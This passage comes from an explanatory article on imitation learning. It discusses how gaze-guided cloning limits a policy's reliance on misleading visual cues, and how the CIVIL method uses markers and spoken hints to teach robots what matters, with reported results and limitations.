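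In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy scored lower with the previous action on screen than plain cloning had scored without it, so gaze training didn't fully make up for the harm of showing that action. A penalty on the map discourages the network from using parts of the image where people didn't look, but doesn't prevent it.

Gaze also can't separate a cause from a correlate in the same place, such as a pedestrian's position and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. A driver who often checks the speedometer will mark the brake light beside it as important. Gaze doesn't help with sounds either. The researchers say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames and not in one part of the picture.

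### Marking and naming what matters

In CIVIL, a method by Dai and colleagues, the teacher points out the relevant objects. Before the demonstrations, the teacher sticks small printed markers on objects such as a cup, and the robot's camera tracks their positions. While demonstrating, the teacher can also name what matters, as in "look at the light on the coffee machine". Software finds the marked and named objects and blacks out the rest of the image.

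Training has two stages. In the first stage, one network learns to extract features from the blacked-out images, and a policy learns to act on them. Some of these features must match the positions of the markers. In the second stage, another network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so that the robot can later work without markers or spoken hints. The researchers also digitally remove the markers from the training images.

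Ten people tried the method on a task in which the robot puts a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach without them, and gave about 9 demonstrations with them and 11 without. The researchers then trained a separate policy on each kind of data, using seven minutes' worth pooled across the participants. Across nine test scenes and three training runs, the policy with the extra guidance succeeded in over 77% of tests and the ordinary behavioral clone in about 40%. Eight of the ten teachers had dealt with robots before, so the result may not carry over to complete beginners.

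In simulation, after 120 demonstrations with a block only on the left or right of a table, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle. The other methods did so less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also had extra scenes with the block in random places and its position recorded, which may explain some of the difference.

The method assumes that teachers know what they act on and can mark it or say it. It can also fail in the second stage, where the full images show objects that were blacked out in the first. If a bowl stands 10 cm to the left of the cup in every image, the second network can learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl and still reproduce the required features perfectly. The extra scenes can prevent this if someone moves the bowl relative to the cup. These scenes take little effort to collect because nobody has to demonstrate an action in them.
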